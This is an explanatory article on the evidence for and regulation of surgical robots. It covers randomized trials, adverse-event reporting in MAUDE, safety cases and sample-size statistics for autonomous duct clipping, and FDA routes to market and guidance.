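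Robotic surgery differs from open surgery in both the instruments and the size of the incision. Smaller incisions alone could explain much of the drop in wound complications, and ordinary keyhole surgery might have achieved the same. The iROC results can therefore help a patient choose between open and robotic surgery, but they do not show how much the robot's precision contributed. ROLARR and REAL test that better because surgeons used small incisions in both groups.

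Staff and patients in iROC also knew which operation each patient had received. This could have affected when doctors sent patients home and how patients rated their recovery, but it is less likely to explain the difference in clots.

In *Cost-Effectiveness of Robot-Assisted Radical Cystectomy vs Open Radical Cystectomy*, Dixon, Hill and colleagues (2023) measured benefit in quality-adjusted life-years, each equal to a year in full health. Robotic surgery gained 0.011 of a quality-adjusted life-year, or about four days in full health, and cost £1,124 more per patient than open surgery. That is roughly £100,000 per quality-adjusted life-year, five times the threshold they applied. They estimated that robotic surgery would have saved £21 per patient if the robotic operations had taken 10% less time.

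Studies that do not assign patients at random often show much larger benefits than randomized trials do. *Survival Outcomes of Open Versus Robot-Assisted Radical Cystectomy* matched 473 Korean patients who had robotic bladder removal with 473 similar patients who had open surgery. Five-year survival was 75.4% after robotic surgery and 56.1% after open surgery. Survival without recurrence was much closer, at 59.6% and 54.8%, and chance could explain that difference. If robotic surgery had removed the cancer better, recurrences should have fallen too. Surgeons may have chosen the robot for patients who were healthier in ways the matching missed. The operations also took place between 2003 and 2024, and if more of the robotic ones came late in that period, those patients would have had better general care.

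Trials have also shown that smaller incisions do not always lead to better outcomes. The article *Robotic surgery* describes a trial of 631 women with early cervical cancer, in which those who had minimally invasive removal of the womb, including robotic surgery, survived less well than those who had open surgery. Guidelines changed as a result. Comparing only incision size and recovery time would have missed the difference in survival, the most important outcome. The trial did not compare robotic surgery with ordinary keyhole surgery, so the robot may not have caused the difference.

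### Other operations and the role of funding

Robots have also helped in another operation close to nerves. Geropoulos and colleagues describe REVATE, a trial of 203 patients in Asia who were having the oesophagus removed for cancer. Surgeons had to clear lymph nodes beside a nerve that controls the vocal cords. Six months later, 5.8% of the robotic group had permanent palsy of this nerve, compared with 20% of the group who had camera-guided surgery without a robot. Leaks from the new join were more common with the robot (11.7% compared with 6%), but the trial was too small to show whether this difference was real.

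The robot seems to help much less with hernias. In the RIVAL trial of 102 patients with groin hernias, pain, quality of life and recurrence over two years were similar after robotic and ordinary keyhole repair. Surgeons can usually repair a groin hernia well with ordinary keyhole instruments, so there may be little room for a robot to improve the result.

Funding can influence a trial without anyone altering the data, because a company that pays for a study may prefer to compare its robot with open surgery, where the robot's smaller incisions alone give it an advantage. Catto and colleagues report that the iROC investigators designed their study and two charities funded it, though Intuitive supplied the robotic consumables free of charge. Dixon and colleagues still included the cost of instruments in their analysis, so the free supplies should not have made the robot look cheaper than it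 was.

Public money paid for most of the RACER-Knee trial. Stryker, which makes Mako, paid the extra costs of robotic surgery but took no part in the analysis. HealthDay notes that several of the trial's authors had ties to device companies. Those ties are less of a concern when the result disappoints the manufacturer.

### What reports of harm contain

A fault that injures one patient in 10,000 will usually not show up even in a trial of 1,000 patients. Regulators therefore also collect adverse event reports, which describe cases where a device malfunctioned or may have contributed to harm. The FDA keeps its public reports in a database called MAUDE.

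In *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (2016), Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues used software to sort the MAUDE reports on surgical robots from 2000 to 2013. According to the review *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery* (2026), they counted 10,624 reports, including 144 of deaths, 1,391 of injuries and 8,061 of malfunctions, over a period with an estimated 1.75 million robotic operations.

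| Problem reported | Share of reports |
|---|---|
| Burnt or broken pieces of instrument falling into the patient | 14.7% |
| Electrical arcing (sparks) | 10.5% |
| Instrument activating unintentionally | 8.6% |
| System or software error | 5.0% |
| Video or imaging problem | 2.6% |

In 10.4% of cases, the team interrupted the operation to restart the robot, switch to another method or reschedule. Most of the named faults involved instruments and electricity, not software. The study is mainly of historical interest because manufacturers have replaced many of the robots and instruments it covered.

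Newer analyses tend to look at one kind of surgery. *Adverse events associated with robotic-assistance in total hip arthroplasty* (Graefe, Kirchner and colleagues, 2024) covers 521 US reports on robotic hip replacement from 2017 to 2021. Hardware failure during the operation made up 55.7% of the events. *Failure modes of robotic-assisted arthroplasty platforms in Australia* (Rowe and Rowe, 2026) covers 140 Australian reports on joint-replacement robots from July 2012 to December 2025. Of these, 46 concerned the ROSA robot, 45 Mako and one VELYS. These counts don't show that VELYS is the safest, because surgeons may have used it far less.

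### Why the reports cannot give a rate of harm

Alemzadeh and colleagues calculated that, from 2007 onwards, there were about 83 reports of injury or death for every 100,000 robotic operations. This is a rate of reporting, and the true rate of harm could be very different. Dividing the 144 reported deaths by 1.75 million operations gives about 8 per 100,000. In ROLARR, 0.9% of patients died within 30 days, or 900 per 100,000. Rectal cancer surgery is riskier than most operations, and the robot may not have contributed to those deaths. But ROLARR's figure includes every death, while MAUDE contains only cases that someone connected to a device and reported.

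Different reporting habits can make a safer robot look more dangerous. Suppose two robots each injure 100 patients in 10,000 operations. If one manufacturer reports 80 injuries and the other reports 20, the more open company's robot appears four times as harmful. As with the TruDi navigation system, several reports may describe the same injury. MAUDE also does not show how many operations took place, so researchers have to estimate that number from other sources.

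It is even harder to establish what caused an adverse event. In RACER-Knee, the robotic group and the comparison group each had 16 serious adverse events. If the trial had followed only the robotic patients, their 16 events might have looked like a warning about Mako. A report on a single patient has no comparison group.

Manufacturers file more than 95% of the incident reports the FDA receives about their devices, according to RAPS, and they normally have 30 days to do so after learning of an event. A 2025 BMJ study of 4.4 million reports on all kinds of medical devices found that only 71% arrived on time, according to MedTech Dive. Another 9.1% took more than 180 days, and 15.5% had missing or invalid dates. Three manufacturers accounted for more than half of the late reports, so the delays may reflect the practices of a few companies more than a general failure.

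Reporting delays matter most for a new device. If a software update started causing injuries in January and the manufacturer took more than 180 days to report them, the FDA might not learn of the problem until July, while hospitals kept using the device.

The FDA let certain manufacturers send quarterly spreadsheets instead of separate incident reports. When KFF Health News' *Hidden Harm* looked into the programme, more than a million reports from about 15 years were in a database that only the agency could search. According to Kenner's (2026) article for the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing*, the FDA ended the programme and released the old reports in 2019, but summary reporting continued through exemptions that the agency did not make public.

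Kenner describes a November 2026 BMJ study of these later summaries. In 57% of them, the manufacturer had identified no problem with the device or its use, and in 38% it had chosen "insufficient information" to describe the device problem. Manufacturers also wrongly labelled 11% of the summaries as covering a single event, which hid nearly 12,000 events. The study covered medical devices in general, so it does not show how many of the hidden events involved surgical robots.

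An editorial published with the 2025 study proposed a better method, active surveillance, in which researchers look for problems in records of routine care (quoted in BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*, 2025). Hospital records could supply the number of operations and the outcome of each, whether or not anyone suspected the device. They would not establish whether the device caused those outcomes, since sicker patients may still be more likely to have one kind of surgery than another.

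### Reporting errors by AI and autonomous robots

Grouping reports on AI with reports on ordinary software further limits their usefulness. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) sorted device problems into a standard set of 27 categories, one of which covers both AI and ordinary programs. Counting the reports in that category therefore cannot show whether a neural network mislabelled an artery or a conventional program crashed.

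Taylor (2026), in *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*, reported in August that healthcare providers can now also report AI-related risks through the network run by ECRI, a US patient safety organisation. Providers may notice errors that a manufacturer would never learn about, such as a misleading overlay that a surgeon ignored. But these reports will not yield a rate either unless hospitals also record how often they use each AI system.

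Autonomous robots will make harm harder to recognise as well as to count. When a surgeon controls the instruments, any movement the surgeon did not command is plainly a malfunction, so Alemzadeh and colleagues could give unintended activation its own category. When a robot clips a duct by itself, the surgeon does not command the individual movements, and the robot may clip the wrong duct without any hardware fault. Investigators then have to judge whether the software misidentified the anatomy, the surgeon exposed the wrong structure or the patient's anatomy was unusual. They would need the camera images, the software's instructions to the instruments and a record of when the surgeon stepped in.

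## Building the safety case for autonomous surgical steps

Before a robot clips and cuts a patient's cystic duct by itself, its maker needs a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the robot is acceptably safe for a stated use. The example below is a hypothetical product that works like SRT-H, which completed this step on all eight test gallbladders outside the body. The product's safety case has to state which patients the robot is for, what could go wrong, what prevents each problem, how good the evidence for each safeguard is, and how much risk remains.

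### What the standards require

ISO 14971, the international standard for medical device risk management, defines risk as the combination of a harm's likelihood and severity. *Risk control in the third edition of ISO 14971*, from the British standards body BSI, explains the order in which manufacturers should reduce a risk. They try to design it out, and if they can't, they add protective measures such as barriers and alarms. Warnings and training come last. Manufacturers also have to check that each measure works and creates no new risk. If the remaining risk is unacceptable and the benefits do not outweigh it, they have to change the device, restrict its use or abandon it.

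IEC 80601-2-77, part of the International Electrotechnical Commission's *Medical electrical equipment* (2019) series, covers surgical robots. It requires that a robot not create an unacceptable risk when essential information, such as the camera picture, or control of the instrument's movement degrades. It also defines a "protective stop", which halts the robot but lets it resume. The standard's working group assumed that the surgeon always keeps some control or supervision. A revision, IEC's *Medical electrical equipment* (2026), is still a draft.

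IEC TR 60601-4-1 (*Medical electrical equipment*, 2017) offers guidance on machines with some autonomy. It directs manufacturers to consider whether operators understand what the machine is doing and can detect its errors, and how fast they can react.

In June 2026, ISO's *Medical devices* (2026) added guidance on machine learning. The final draft advises manufacturers to set pass marks before testing, so that the results cannot influence the marks. The guidance does not apply to devices that use large language models or generative AI. That leaves out many of the general-purpose robot models that researchers hope to use in surgery, because developers often build these models on language models.

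### The stated use

The stated use might read as follows. In adults having a planned gallbladder removal, the robot places three clips on the cystic duct and cuts between the second and third. Before the robot starts, a surgeon clears the surrounding tissue, identifies the duct and marks it on the screen, and then stays at the console throughout. The robot is not for patients with severe inflammation or unusual anatomy.

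*Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (2025) recommends that developers of robots at nuclear sites limit their safety claims to the autonomous parts and use proven technology for the rest. The clipping robot's maker could therefore rely on existing evidence for the arms and motors and concentrate on the software that moves them.

Each limit on use also means that someone has to recognise the patients it excludes. Hansen and colleagues could set aside unusual pig gallbladders before they started recording. In a hospital, the surgeon would have to make that judgement during the operation, and the safety case would need evidence that surgeons make it reliably.

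### Hazards and controls

| Hazard | Control | Evidence needed | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong duct | The surgeon marks the duct, and a separate check confirms the anatomy before the first clip | Expert review of marked ducts in varied patients; tests of the check on difficult views | The surgeon and the check make the same mistake |
| Loose clip | The robot displays each clip's planned position and will not cut until the camera confirms that all three clips are closed | Clip positions and leak tests on real tissue | A clip that looks secure slips off later |
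| Bleeding | The robot limits its force, and the surgeon has a second instrument ready | Live-animal tests with deliberate bleeding | Blood hides the source before the surgeon reaches it |
| Lost camera view | A simple detector triggers a pause suited to what the robot is doing | Tests that block or freeze the picture at every stage | A smear distorts the picture without triggering the detector |

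Clipping the wrong duct is the hardest of these hazards to control. In *When accuracy hides risk*, Xiang, Yu and Xu (2026) tested software that checks, before the first clip, whether the surgeon has reached the critical view of safety. Three experts had rated each video. The researchers set the software's threshold so that it would wrongly approve about 10% of inadequate views, and on new videos it approved 25 of 238 such views. But it approved eight (21%) of the 39 inadequate views that one of the three experts had considered adequate. Five of those eight failed the requirement that exactly two structures enter the gallbladder, the requirement most directly tied to clipping the wrong duct.

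More accurate software could make this worse. In the training videos, 27% of the inadequate views were disputed. Suppose the software wrongly approves 6% of the clearly inadequate views and 21% of the disputed ones, or about 10% of all inadequate views. If a better version cuts the 6% to 3% and its maker resets the threshold to keep the overall rate at 10%, the software will wrongly approve 29% of the disputed views.

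Xiang and colleagues also tried a stricter threshold that limits errors on disputed views separately. It approved only two of the 39, but just 10% of the adequate views in time, down from 35%. Seven of its 15 approvals were still wrong. A robot that waited for this software would rarely start, and it could not rely on the approvals it received. A dye or an X-ray that shows the ducts' course is a more independent check, because it does not depend on the surface appearance that may have misled the surgeon.

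For loose clips, the evidence is better but still comes from artificial tissue. *Point Cloud Segmentation for Autonomous Clip Positioning in Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* (Gyenes, Franke and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that finds the duct and artery with a 3D camera and displays its planned path for a person to approve or adjust. The clip was 6.5 mm wide and the silicone tubes were 5 mm across, leaving 0.75 mm on each side. The software located its targets within that margin 95% of the time, and the robot positioned every clip successfully. This shows that a robot can put a clip in the right place, but it doesn't show whether the clip would hold on a wet, swollen duct. The paper also notes that 3D cameras small enough for keyhole surgery are less accurate.

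SRT-H's test, on organs outside the body, provides almost no evidence on bleeding.

Engineers can test how a robot responds to a lost camera view by causing the fault deliberately. Alemzadeh, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Systems-theoretic Safety Assessment of Robotic Telesurgical Systems*, worked out how a research robot's control system could become unsafe, then automatically inserted faults into different parts of its software. For the clipping robot, testers could freeze the picture while a clip is open, half closed and fully closed, since the safe response differs in each case.

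A safety case also has to cover unplanned faults. *Surgical Master Console Using General-Purpose Robot Arms* (2026) describes an operation on a pig in which feedback from the robot stalled for 3.7 minutes and the software needed a restart. The researchers left this period out of their analysis of the surgeon's movements. That is reasonable for measuring movement, but a safety case would have to explain what would have happened if the robot had been holding a bleeding vessel during the stall.

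### How many operations are enough

If the true failure rate is f and the operations are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − f)ⁿ. The highest failure rate still compatible with the results, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%. For SRT-H's eight successes:

(1 − f)⁸ = 0.05, so f = 31%

A robot that failed in almost a third of operations would still succeed eight times in a row about one time in 20. After a larger number of operations, n, without a failure, the upper 95% confidence limit on the failure rate is close to 3/n. Showing at this confidence level that serious injuries occur in fewer than 3 of every 1,000 operations therefore takes about 1,000 operations if none causes a serious injury, and more if any does.

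| Serious injuries observed | Operations needed to show a rate below 3 in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 1,000 |
| 1 | about 1,580 |
| 2 | about 2,100 |

A robot that caused 3 major bile duct injuries per 1,000 operations, about the same rate as surgeons today, would have only a 5% chance of completing 1,000 operations without one. Even a robot that caused 1 per 1,000 would have only a 37% chance. To have an 80% chance, the robot would need to cause, on average, only about 1 injury per 4,500 operations.

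Few makers could run such a trial before selling the robot. They can instead count errors that happen more often than injuries but could lead to one, such as the robot reaching for the wrong duct before the surgeon stops it. This requires far fewer operations, but it is useful only if those errors predict injuries.

### Independent cases and a representative mix

The calculation assumes that each operation provides new information. *Modular magnetic soft robotic catheter enables visualized intervention in the pancreatobiliary tree* (2026) reports 22 attempts to insert a catheter, but in only two pigs. If something about those animals made the task easier, all 22 attempts benefited.

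Operations at the same hospital also tend to have similar outcomes, because they share surgeons, equipment and habits. Statisticians adjust for this by dividing the number of operations by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of operations per hospital and ρ measures how similar outcomes are within a hospital, from 0 to 1. With 50 operations at each of 20 hospitals and ρ = 0.02, the 1,000 operations provide about as much information as 505 independent ones. If none causes a serious injury, the upper limit on the injury rate is then about 6 per 1,000, compared with 3 per 1,000 if all the operations were independent.

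The mix of patients matters just as much. Suppose a robot injures 1 in 1,000 patients with ordinary anatomy and 30 in 1,000 with difficult anatomy. If a tenth of patients have difficult anatomy, the overall rate is 3.9 per 1,000. A trial that admitted only ordinary cases would produce an estimate of about 1 per 1,000, roughly a quarter of the injury rate once hospitals used the robot on everyone.

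A large trial can also include too few difficult cases to support any conclusion about them. Xiang and colleagues calculate that showing a group's error rate is below 10%, at 90% confidence, takes at least 22 error-free cases from that group, and showing it is below 1% takes 230.

### From simulation to patients

Simulation is the cheapest way to find failures, and it lets developers repeat rare events thousands of times. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025) describes a neural-network simulator with explicit rules for success. A cut counts only if the scissors close between the second and third clips, and a run fails if unrealistic physics affects the result. But even a million safe simulated operations show only that the robot is safe in the simulator, and developers learn nothing about tearing if the simulated duct never tears.

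Tissue outside the body adds real textures and shapes, and live animals add bleeding, breathing and swelling. In the catheter study, operators had learned to steer by leaning the instrument on the surrounding surface, which worked less well in live pigs than in an artificial model. But animal studies are usually too small to establish a failure rate. The policy that Yee and colleagues tested removed the appendix in three of four rabbits, which is compatible with a failure rate of up to 75%.

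Silent running can provide many human cases without putting patients at risk. The software watches a normal operation and records where it would place each clip, while the surgeon works without seeing its output. Experts can later check whether the software chose the right duct. This tests recognition well but movement poorly, because only the surgeon's instruments change the tissue. A small error by the robot might pull the duct into a position that never appears in the recordings.

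Human trials can then follow IDEAL (idea, development, exploration, assessment and long-term study), a framework for testing new surgical methods. A surgical team would start with a few closely watched patients, approving every clip, and then refine the method in a small group. More surgeons and hospitals would then join, to show how results vary and how long surgeons take to learn the method. A randomised trial would compare the robot with the usual operation, and a registry would follow patients for years to detect rare injuries. After 30 operations without a failure, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as about 10%, and after 300 it could be about 1%, so the early stages can justify moving to the next stage but not general use.

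Many robots reach the market with less evidence than this. In *Clinical Evaluation of Collaborative Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Coste, Barbot and Chevalier examined ten surgical robots on sale that they judged to use AI. Only six of the 30 studies they analysed involved more than one centre. They also point out that a system's performance depends on its user, so a trial with one expert surgeon is weak evidence of how other surgeons would perform with it.

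### Whether the surgeon counts as a safety control

Yip and Das suggested in 2017 that a surgeon's review of a robot's plans could fulfill the robot's duty to protect patients. This approach suits a bone-milling robot, whose whole path the surgeon can inspect beforehand, better than SRT-H, whose software generates only about two seconds of movement at a time.

Supervision also ranks low in the order that BSI describes. It depends on a person noticing a problem and acting, so it is closer to an alarm or a warning than to a safe design. But surgeons do catch errors, so a safety case can reasonably count supervision for hazards that the surgeon can see in time to act, provided the maker has measured how often surgeons succeed.

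The financial case for counting it is strong. Injuries need both a robot error and a surgeon who misses it:

P(injury) = P(robot error) × P(surgeon misses it, given that error)

If the robot makes a dangerous error in at most 3% of operations and surgeons miss at most 10% of those errors, at most 3 patients in 1,000 are injured. The maker could show the first limit with 99 operations without a dangerous error and the second with 29 test errors that surgeons all catch. That is 128 tests, compared with the 1,000 operations needed to test the injury rate directly, but the combined confidence would be only 90%.

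The weak point is the phrase "given that error", because surgeons may catch 99% of sudden jerks but miss the error half the time when the robot targets the wrong duct, especially if they marked that duct themselves. The 29 test errors therefore have to resemble the robot's real ones. They should come without warning, after a long run of good performance, and each should involve a different surgeon. Testers would also have to measure takeover times and count a catch only if the surgeon acted before contact. They could run these tests on a simulator or an animal, but not by deliberately causing errors in patients.

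### When an update invalidates the evidence

The evidence in a safety case applies only to the version of the software that produced it, so even an improvement to the software can invalidate the safety argument. Xiang and colleagues locked their code, networks and thresholds before they downloaded the expert ratings for the final test. They ran each video through one of five trained versions of their system. They did not average the five, a common way to improve accuracy, because averaging would have changed the scores and made their thresholds invalid.

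Frequent updates also prevent evidence from building up. If a maker releases a new version every three months and hospitals use each one in 250 operations, no version reaches 1,000 operations. Even with no injuries, the upper limit on each version's injury rate would be about 12 per 1,000 operations. The maker can pool results across versions only if it shows that the changes could not have affected safety.

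Retesting a robot after a change is easier if its parts are separate. In a system like the one built by Gyenes and colleagues, a new network for finding the duct would require new tests of recognition, but the tests of the motors and force limits would still apply. In SRT-H, a single low-level network generates the movements for every task. Retraining it to place clips better could also change how it cuts, so the maker would have to retest both clipping and cutting.

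### How safe the robot has to be

ISO 14971 requires a manufacturer's top management to set the policy for deciding which risks are acceptable, according to ISO. The standard does not specify which surgeon the robot has to match.

The case for requiring a robot to match only the average surgeon is that most patients cannot choose an exceptional one. If a robot is as safe as the surgeon a patient would otherwise have, rejecting it because a better surgeon works elsewhere does not help that patient. But an average can hide a change in who is harmed, for example if the robot does better on easy cases and worse on difficult ones. A software fault can also affect every hospital that uses the robot at once, whereas one surgeon's bad habit affects only that surgeon's patients.

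Others would require the robot to match the best surgeons, because a maker can copy good software to every hospital and has less excuse for mediocre performance. This standard is hard to apply to rare injuries. A surgeon who removes 100 gallbladders a year and injures 3 patients in 1,000 causes an injury about once every three years, so a lucky average surgeon can look like one of the best for years. Panels could instead compare the quality of dissection and clipping on video, but that measures safety only indirectly.

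A third standard compares the autonomous robot with a surgeon who uses the same technology while keeping control. Suppose surgeons alone injure 3 patients in 1,000, an autonomous robot under supervision injures 2, and a surgeon who does the clipping with the robot's instruments and warnings injures 1.5. The autonomous robot would be safer than the average surgeon working alone, but it would not be the safest way to use the equipment.

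This third standard suits supervised autonomy best, because the surgeon is already in the room and could do the clipping. A lower standard would be easier to justify where no qualified surgeon is available, but a robot that needs a surgeon to expose the duct and supervise does not help there. Meeting the third standard is hard to prove, because a trial with an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 2 and 1.5 injuries per 1,000 would need about 220,000 patients.

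The maker would also have to show what patients gain from the autonomy. Most bile duct injuries come from misreading the anatomy, so a robot that relies on the surgeon to identify the duct could prevent few of them. It would need some other benefit, such as fewer leaks or shorter operations, to justify even a small new risk.

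## How regulators set what a surgical robot may do

The FDA authorises a company to sell a particular surgical robot for a stated purpose, called its indications for use, and US law has no list of decisions that such a robot may make. The stated purpose limits what the robot may do. For example, the FDA's *Product Classification* entry for one type of console robot describes a system that "allows a qualified user to perform surgical techniques". Under that definition, the user performs the surgery, so a robot that clipped a duct by itself would not fit, even if it were safe.

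A surgical robot's authorised use can be much narrower than what its hardware can do. A clearance reproduced by Innolitics added one operation, a repair of a floppy windpipe, to the labelling of two da Vinci models without any technical change. Before the clearance, Intuitive could not market them for that operation. At an FDA meeting in 2015, companies and physicians argued for regulating these robots like any other surgical tool, by function rather than by operation, according to The Gray Sheet's *Regulate Robotic Surgery Devices By Function, Not Indication, Stakeholders Tell FDA* (2015). Regulating by function makes sense for a grasper that a surgeon controls, because the surgeon adapts it to each operation, but it makes less sense for a learned policy, which may place clips well on a gallbladder and badly anywhere else.

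Software that only advises the surgeon can also be a regulated device. *Autonomous Decision-making in Medical Devices* (Agler, 2026), a talk by an FDA official responsible for surgical devices, lists four conditions that advisory software must meet to avoid being regulated as a device. One is that it does not process medical images. An overlay that marks safe tissue on live video fails that condition, even though the surgeon makes every movement.

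### The three US routes to market

| Route | When it applies | What the maker has to show | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | A comparable device is already legally on sale | The new device is substantially equivalent to it | Da Vinci's force feedback instruments |
| De Novo | Nothing comparable exists, but the risk is low or moderate | Safety and effectiveness, given conditions that the FDA sets | AquaBeam, the water-jet prostate robot |
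| Premarket approval | The risk is high | Safety and effectiveness, on the device's own evidence | Implanted defibrillators |

In a 510(k) review, the FDA first checks whether the new device has the same intended use as the older one, called the predicate. If the technology differs, the agency considers whether the difference raises different questions of safety and effectiveness. If it does not, the maker still has to show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate. A device that fails this comparison goes into the high-risk class by default, and its maker has to seek a De Novo classification or premarket approval.

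A De Novo decision creates a new category of device and sets conditions for it, called special controls. When the FDA authorised MIRA, a small robot for bowel surgery, it required makers of such robots to provide a training programme and to test whether users could operate the controls safely (FDA (2024)). The label must also summarise the clinical results and warn that nobody has evaluated the robot's effect on cancer outcomes. Later robots of the same type can use MIRA as a predicate.

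US regulators do not object to autonomy in principle, since they have approved implanted defibrillators, which detect a dangerous heart rhythm and deliver a shock without a person's approval. But a defibrillator reads one kind of signal and has only a few possible responses, whereas a robot removing a gallbladder has to interpret a changing image and choose among many movements.

### Whether comparison suits growing autonomy

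Critics of the 510(k) route argue that it can let a machine gain authority in small steps. Suppose a company sells a teleoperated robot, then adds a camera that follows the instruments. The next model suctions blood by itself, the one after holds tissue at a steady tension, and the last places clips. The company can compare each model with the one before, and each comparison may look reasonable. But the last robot does something that only surgeons did when the series began, and the company may never have compared it with a surgeon.

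Small losses of safety can build up in the same way. If each model injures 10% more patients than its predecessor, a difference too small for most trials to detect, the eighth successor injures more than twice as many as the original.

The legal categories are also old. The FDA's clearance letter for *da Vinci Force Feedback Instruments* places them under the regulation for "endoscope and accessories". In a white paper on AI regulation, SAGES, an American society of gastrointestinal and endoscopic surgeons, argues that the device classes were designed for products with fixed functions. Its examples include powered staplers that sense how compressed the tissue is. These staplers can respond to the tissue in a way that older ones could not, though most people would not call them robots.

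AquaBeam's history supports the critics to some extent. The FDA authorized it through De Novo in 2017, supported by the WATER trial, in which surgeons set the contour of the cut. Its successor, Hydros, can use AI to draft part of that contour. The FDA cleared Hydros through 510(k), and the agency's summary for the updated AI model lists no clinical data. The evidence that helps to justify Hydros therefore includes a trial in which surgeons set the contours without AI proposals.

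Defenders of the route can reply that the surgeon still has to authorise the contour, so the AI has not taken over the decision. They can add that the FDA may demand clinical data within a 510(k) review, and Lee and colleagues found such data more often for the more autonomous robots. Requiring premarket approval for every automatic function would also delay useful but minor improvements. Moon Surgical's Maestro, which Agler gives as an example of autonomy, uses machine learning to keep a chosen instrument in the middle of the camera's view, and the surgeon can see at once if it goes wrong.

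The FDA can also reject a maker's comparison of its device with one already on the market. Agler warned that a moderate-risk device may need premarket approval once its maker adds autonomy, and advised companies to ask the agency early. The FDA normally gives written feedback within 70 days.

The 510(k) route therefore works reasonably well when a new function leaves the surgeon with the same decisions as before. A robot that clips a duct autonomously should fail the comparison with a teleoperated one, because it raises the new question of whether the software has chosen the right duct. The law allows the FDA to reach that conclusion but leaves it to judge each case, and a company adding one function at a time has a strong incentive to describe each as minor.

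### The device and the surgeon

The FDA regulates the sale of devices, not the practice of medicine. Federal law bars it from interfering when a doctor uses a legally sold device for a purpose not on the label. States license the doctors, and hospitals decide which of them may operate with a robot.

Breast surgery shows the effect of this division. In 2019, the FDA warned that it had not authorised any surgical robot for preventing or treating cancer, and noted that surgeons were already using robots to remove breasts (RAPS's *FDA Urges Caution in Use of Robotic Surgical Devices for Cancer-Related Procedures*). According to a later RAPS article, Intuitive replied that the warning concerned mastectomy and not other procedures, which already had an established requirement of 30 days' follow-up. Thirty days is long enough to detect most surgical complications but too short to show whether a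 cancer returns. Longer follow-up matters because women in the cervical cancer trial had lower survival rates after minimally invasive surgery. In December 2025, the FDA cleared the da Vinci SP for one type of mastectomy.

Off-label use of a teleoperated robot relies on the surgeon's own skill, and a surgeon who has done an operation by hand for years can often adapt. But if a surgeon used an autonomous clipping function on an operation it was not trained for, neither the surgeon's experience nor the maker's tests would show how the software would behave. The maker could prevent such use by programming the function to start only in the authorised operation. The software would then enforce the label, but it would have to recognise the operation correctly, and some surgeons would probably object to losing the choice.

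Training is another area that neither system fully covers. The FDA can require a maker to offer it, as it did with MIRA, but does not certify the surgeons who complete it. The Gray Sheet reported that Intuitive and surgeons disagreed at the 2015 meeting about who should lead training.

### Changes agreed in advance

When a maker retrains a learned system to improve it, the software is no longer the version the FDA reviewed. A change that could significantly affect safety normally needs a new submission. Since 2022, US law has let makers seek authorisation for some changes in advance by including a predetermined change control plan in the original submission. The plan describes the intended changes, their risks, how the maker will test each one and the result each must achieve. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can release those changes without a new submission.

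For a robot that clips the cystic duct, a plan might let the maker retrain the network that recognises the duct, provided the new version makes no mistakes on 299 new test cases. A version that chooses the wrong duct 1% of the time has a 5% chance of passing. But if the maker tries ten such versions, each on its own set of cases, the chance that at least one passes is 40%, so a good plan also has to limit the number of attempts or make the test stricter after each failure.

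Changes under a plan have to stay within the authorised use. Retraining the network to cope with smoke could qualify, but removing the surgeon's approval before each clip should not, because that would transfer a decision from the surgeon to the robot. The law also requires a company to use the version that the FDA reviewed, not one changed under a plan, as the predicate for a new device. This limits the gradual drift that critics of 510(k) worry about.

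Surgeons performed more than 3.1 million da Vinci operations in 2025, according to MedDeviceGuide's *Robotic Surgery Devices*. If an update reached all of those operations and harmed one patient in 10,000, it would harm about 310 people a year.

### The September 2026 draft guidance

On 24 September 2026, the FDA announced draft guidance on what makers of robotically assisted surgical devices should submit before selling them. It appears to be the agency's first formal guidance on the subject, according to *FDA Moves into Oversight for Current, Future Robotic Surgical Systems* (2026), an article by Medmarc, which insures device companies. FDA guidance is not binding, but a company that doesn't follow it usually has to justify another approach.

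The draft covers teleoperated, software-controlled systems under the direct control or supervision of a qualified practitioner. It excludes autonomous robots, certain robotic catheters and remote teleoperation, in which the console is outside the patient's operating room. Even a surgeon in the next room would count as remote. According to Medmarc, the FDA says some of the recommendations may still be relevant to remote and autonomous systems.

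Kelly reported that the 50-page document also includes criteria for visualisation, wireless technology, cybersecurity, sterilisation and labelling. The table lists five of the document's other topics and adds the question each would raise for an autonomous robot.

| Topic in the draft | Main concern with a teleoperated robot | Further question for an autonomous robot |
|---|---|---|
| Latency | How long the instrument trails the surgeon's hand | How far the instrument travels after the surgeon orders a stop |
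| Motion and position control | Whether the instrument goes where the surgeon directed it | Whether the robot chose the right place to go |
| Software | Whether it passes on commands and handles faults reliably | How it behaves with unfamiliar anatomy |
| Clinical data | Whether patients do well | How often surgeons stepped in, and how often they were too late |
| Training | Whether surgeons can use the console | Whether surgeons notice the robot's mistakes |

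A robot could meet every requirement in the middle column and still clip the wrong duct, which is a good reason to write separate guidance for autonomous robots. Separating them from teleoperated robots will be hard, however, because a teleoperated robot may have one automatic function, such as a camera that follows the instruments or, more worryingly, an arm that holds the bowel at a constant tension.

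Industry and patient groups want the FDA to limit the cybersecurity requirements in its draft guidance on robotic surgery devices, align the draft with the agency's other guidance, and answer questions about animal testing and simulation, according to RAPS's *Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in robotic surgery device guidance*. The request for consistency is reasonable, since conflicting advice wastes companies' time without protecting anyone.

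The case for limiting cybersecurity requirements is weaker if surgical robots will use learned policies, because altered camera images can mislead those policies. A simulator can reasonably replace many tests of timing or fault handling, but not tests on living tissue.

### Generative AI and the two-axis proposal

On 18 August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI (Arnold & Porter, *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026). The paper covers general-purpose models and AI agents, so it could matter for robots built on vision-language models. The law firm Katten stresses that it is neither draft guidance nor policy. The FDA stopped accepting comments on 19 October.

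The paper proposes judging risk by both how independently a device acts and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. This avoids a weakness of the 0-to-5 autonomy scales, which can rank a hair-harvesting robot above one used in the brain. Applied to the systems covered earlier, this approach gives roughly the following results.

| System | Independence | Consequence of a wrong output |
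|---|---|---|
| Automatic camera control | High, but only over the view | Usually minor, since the surgeon can correct the view |
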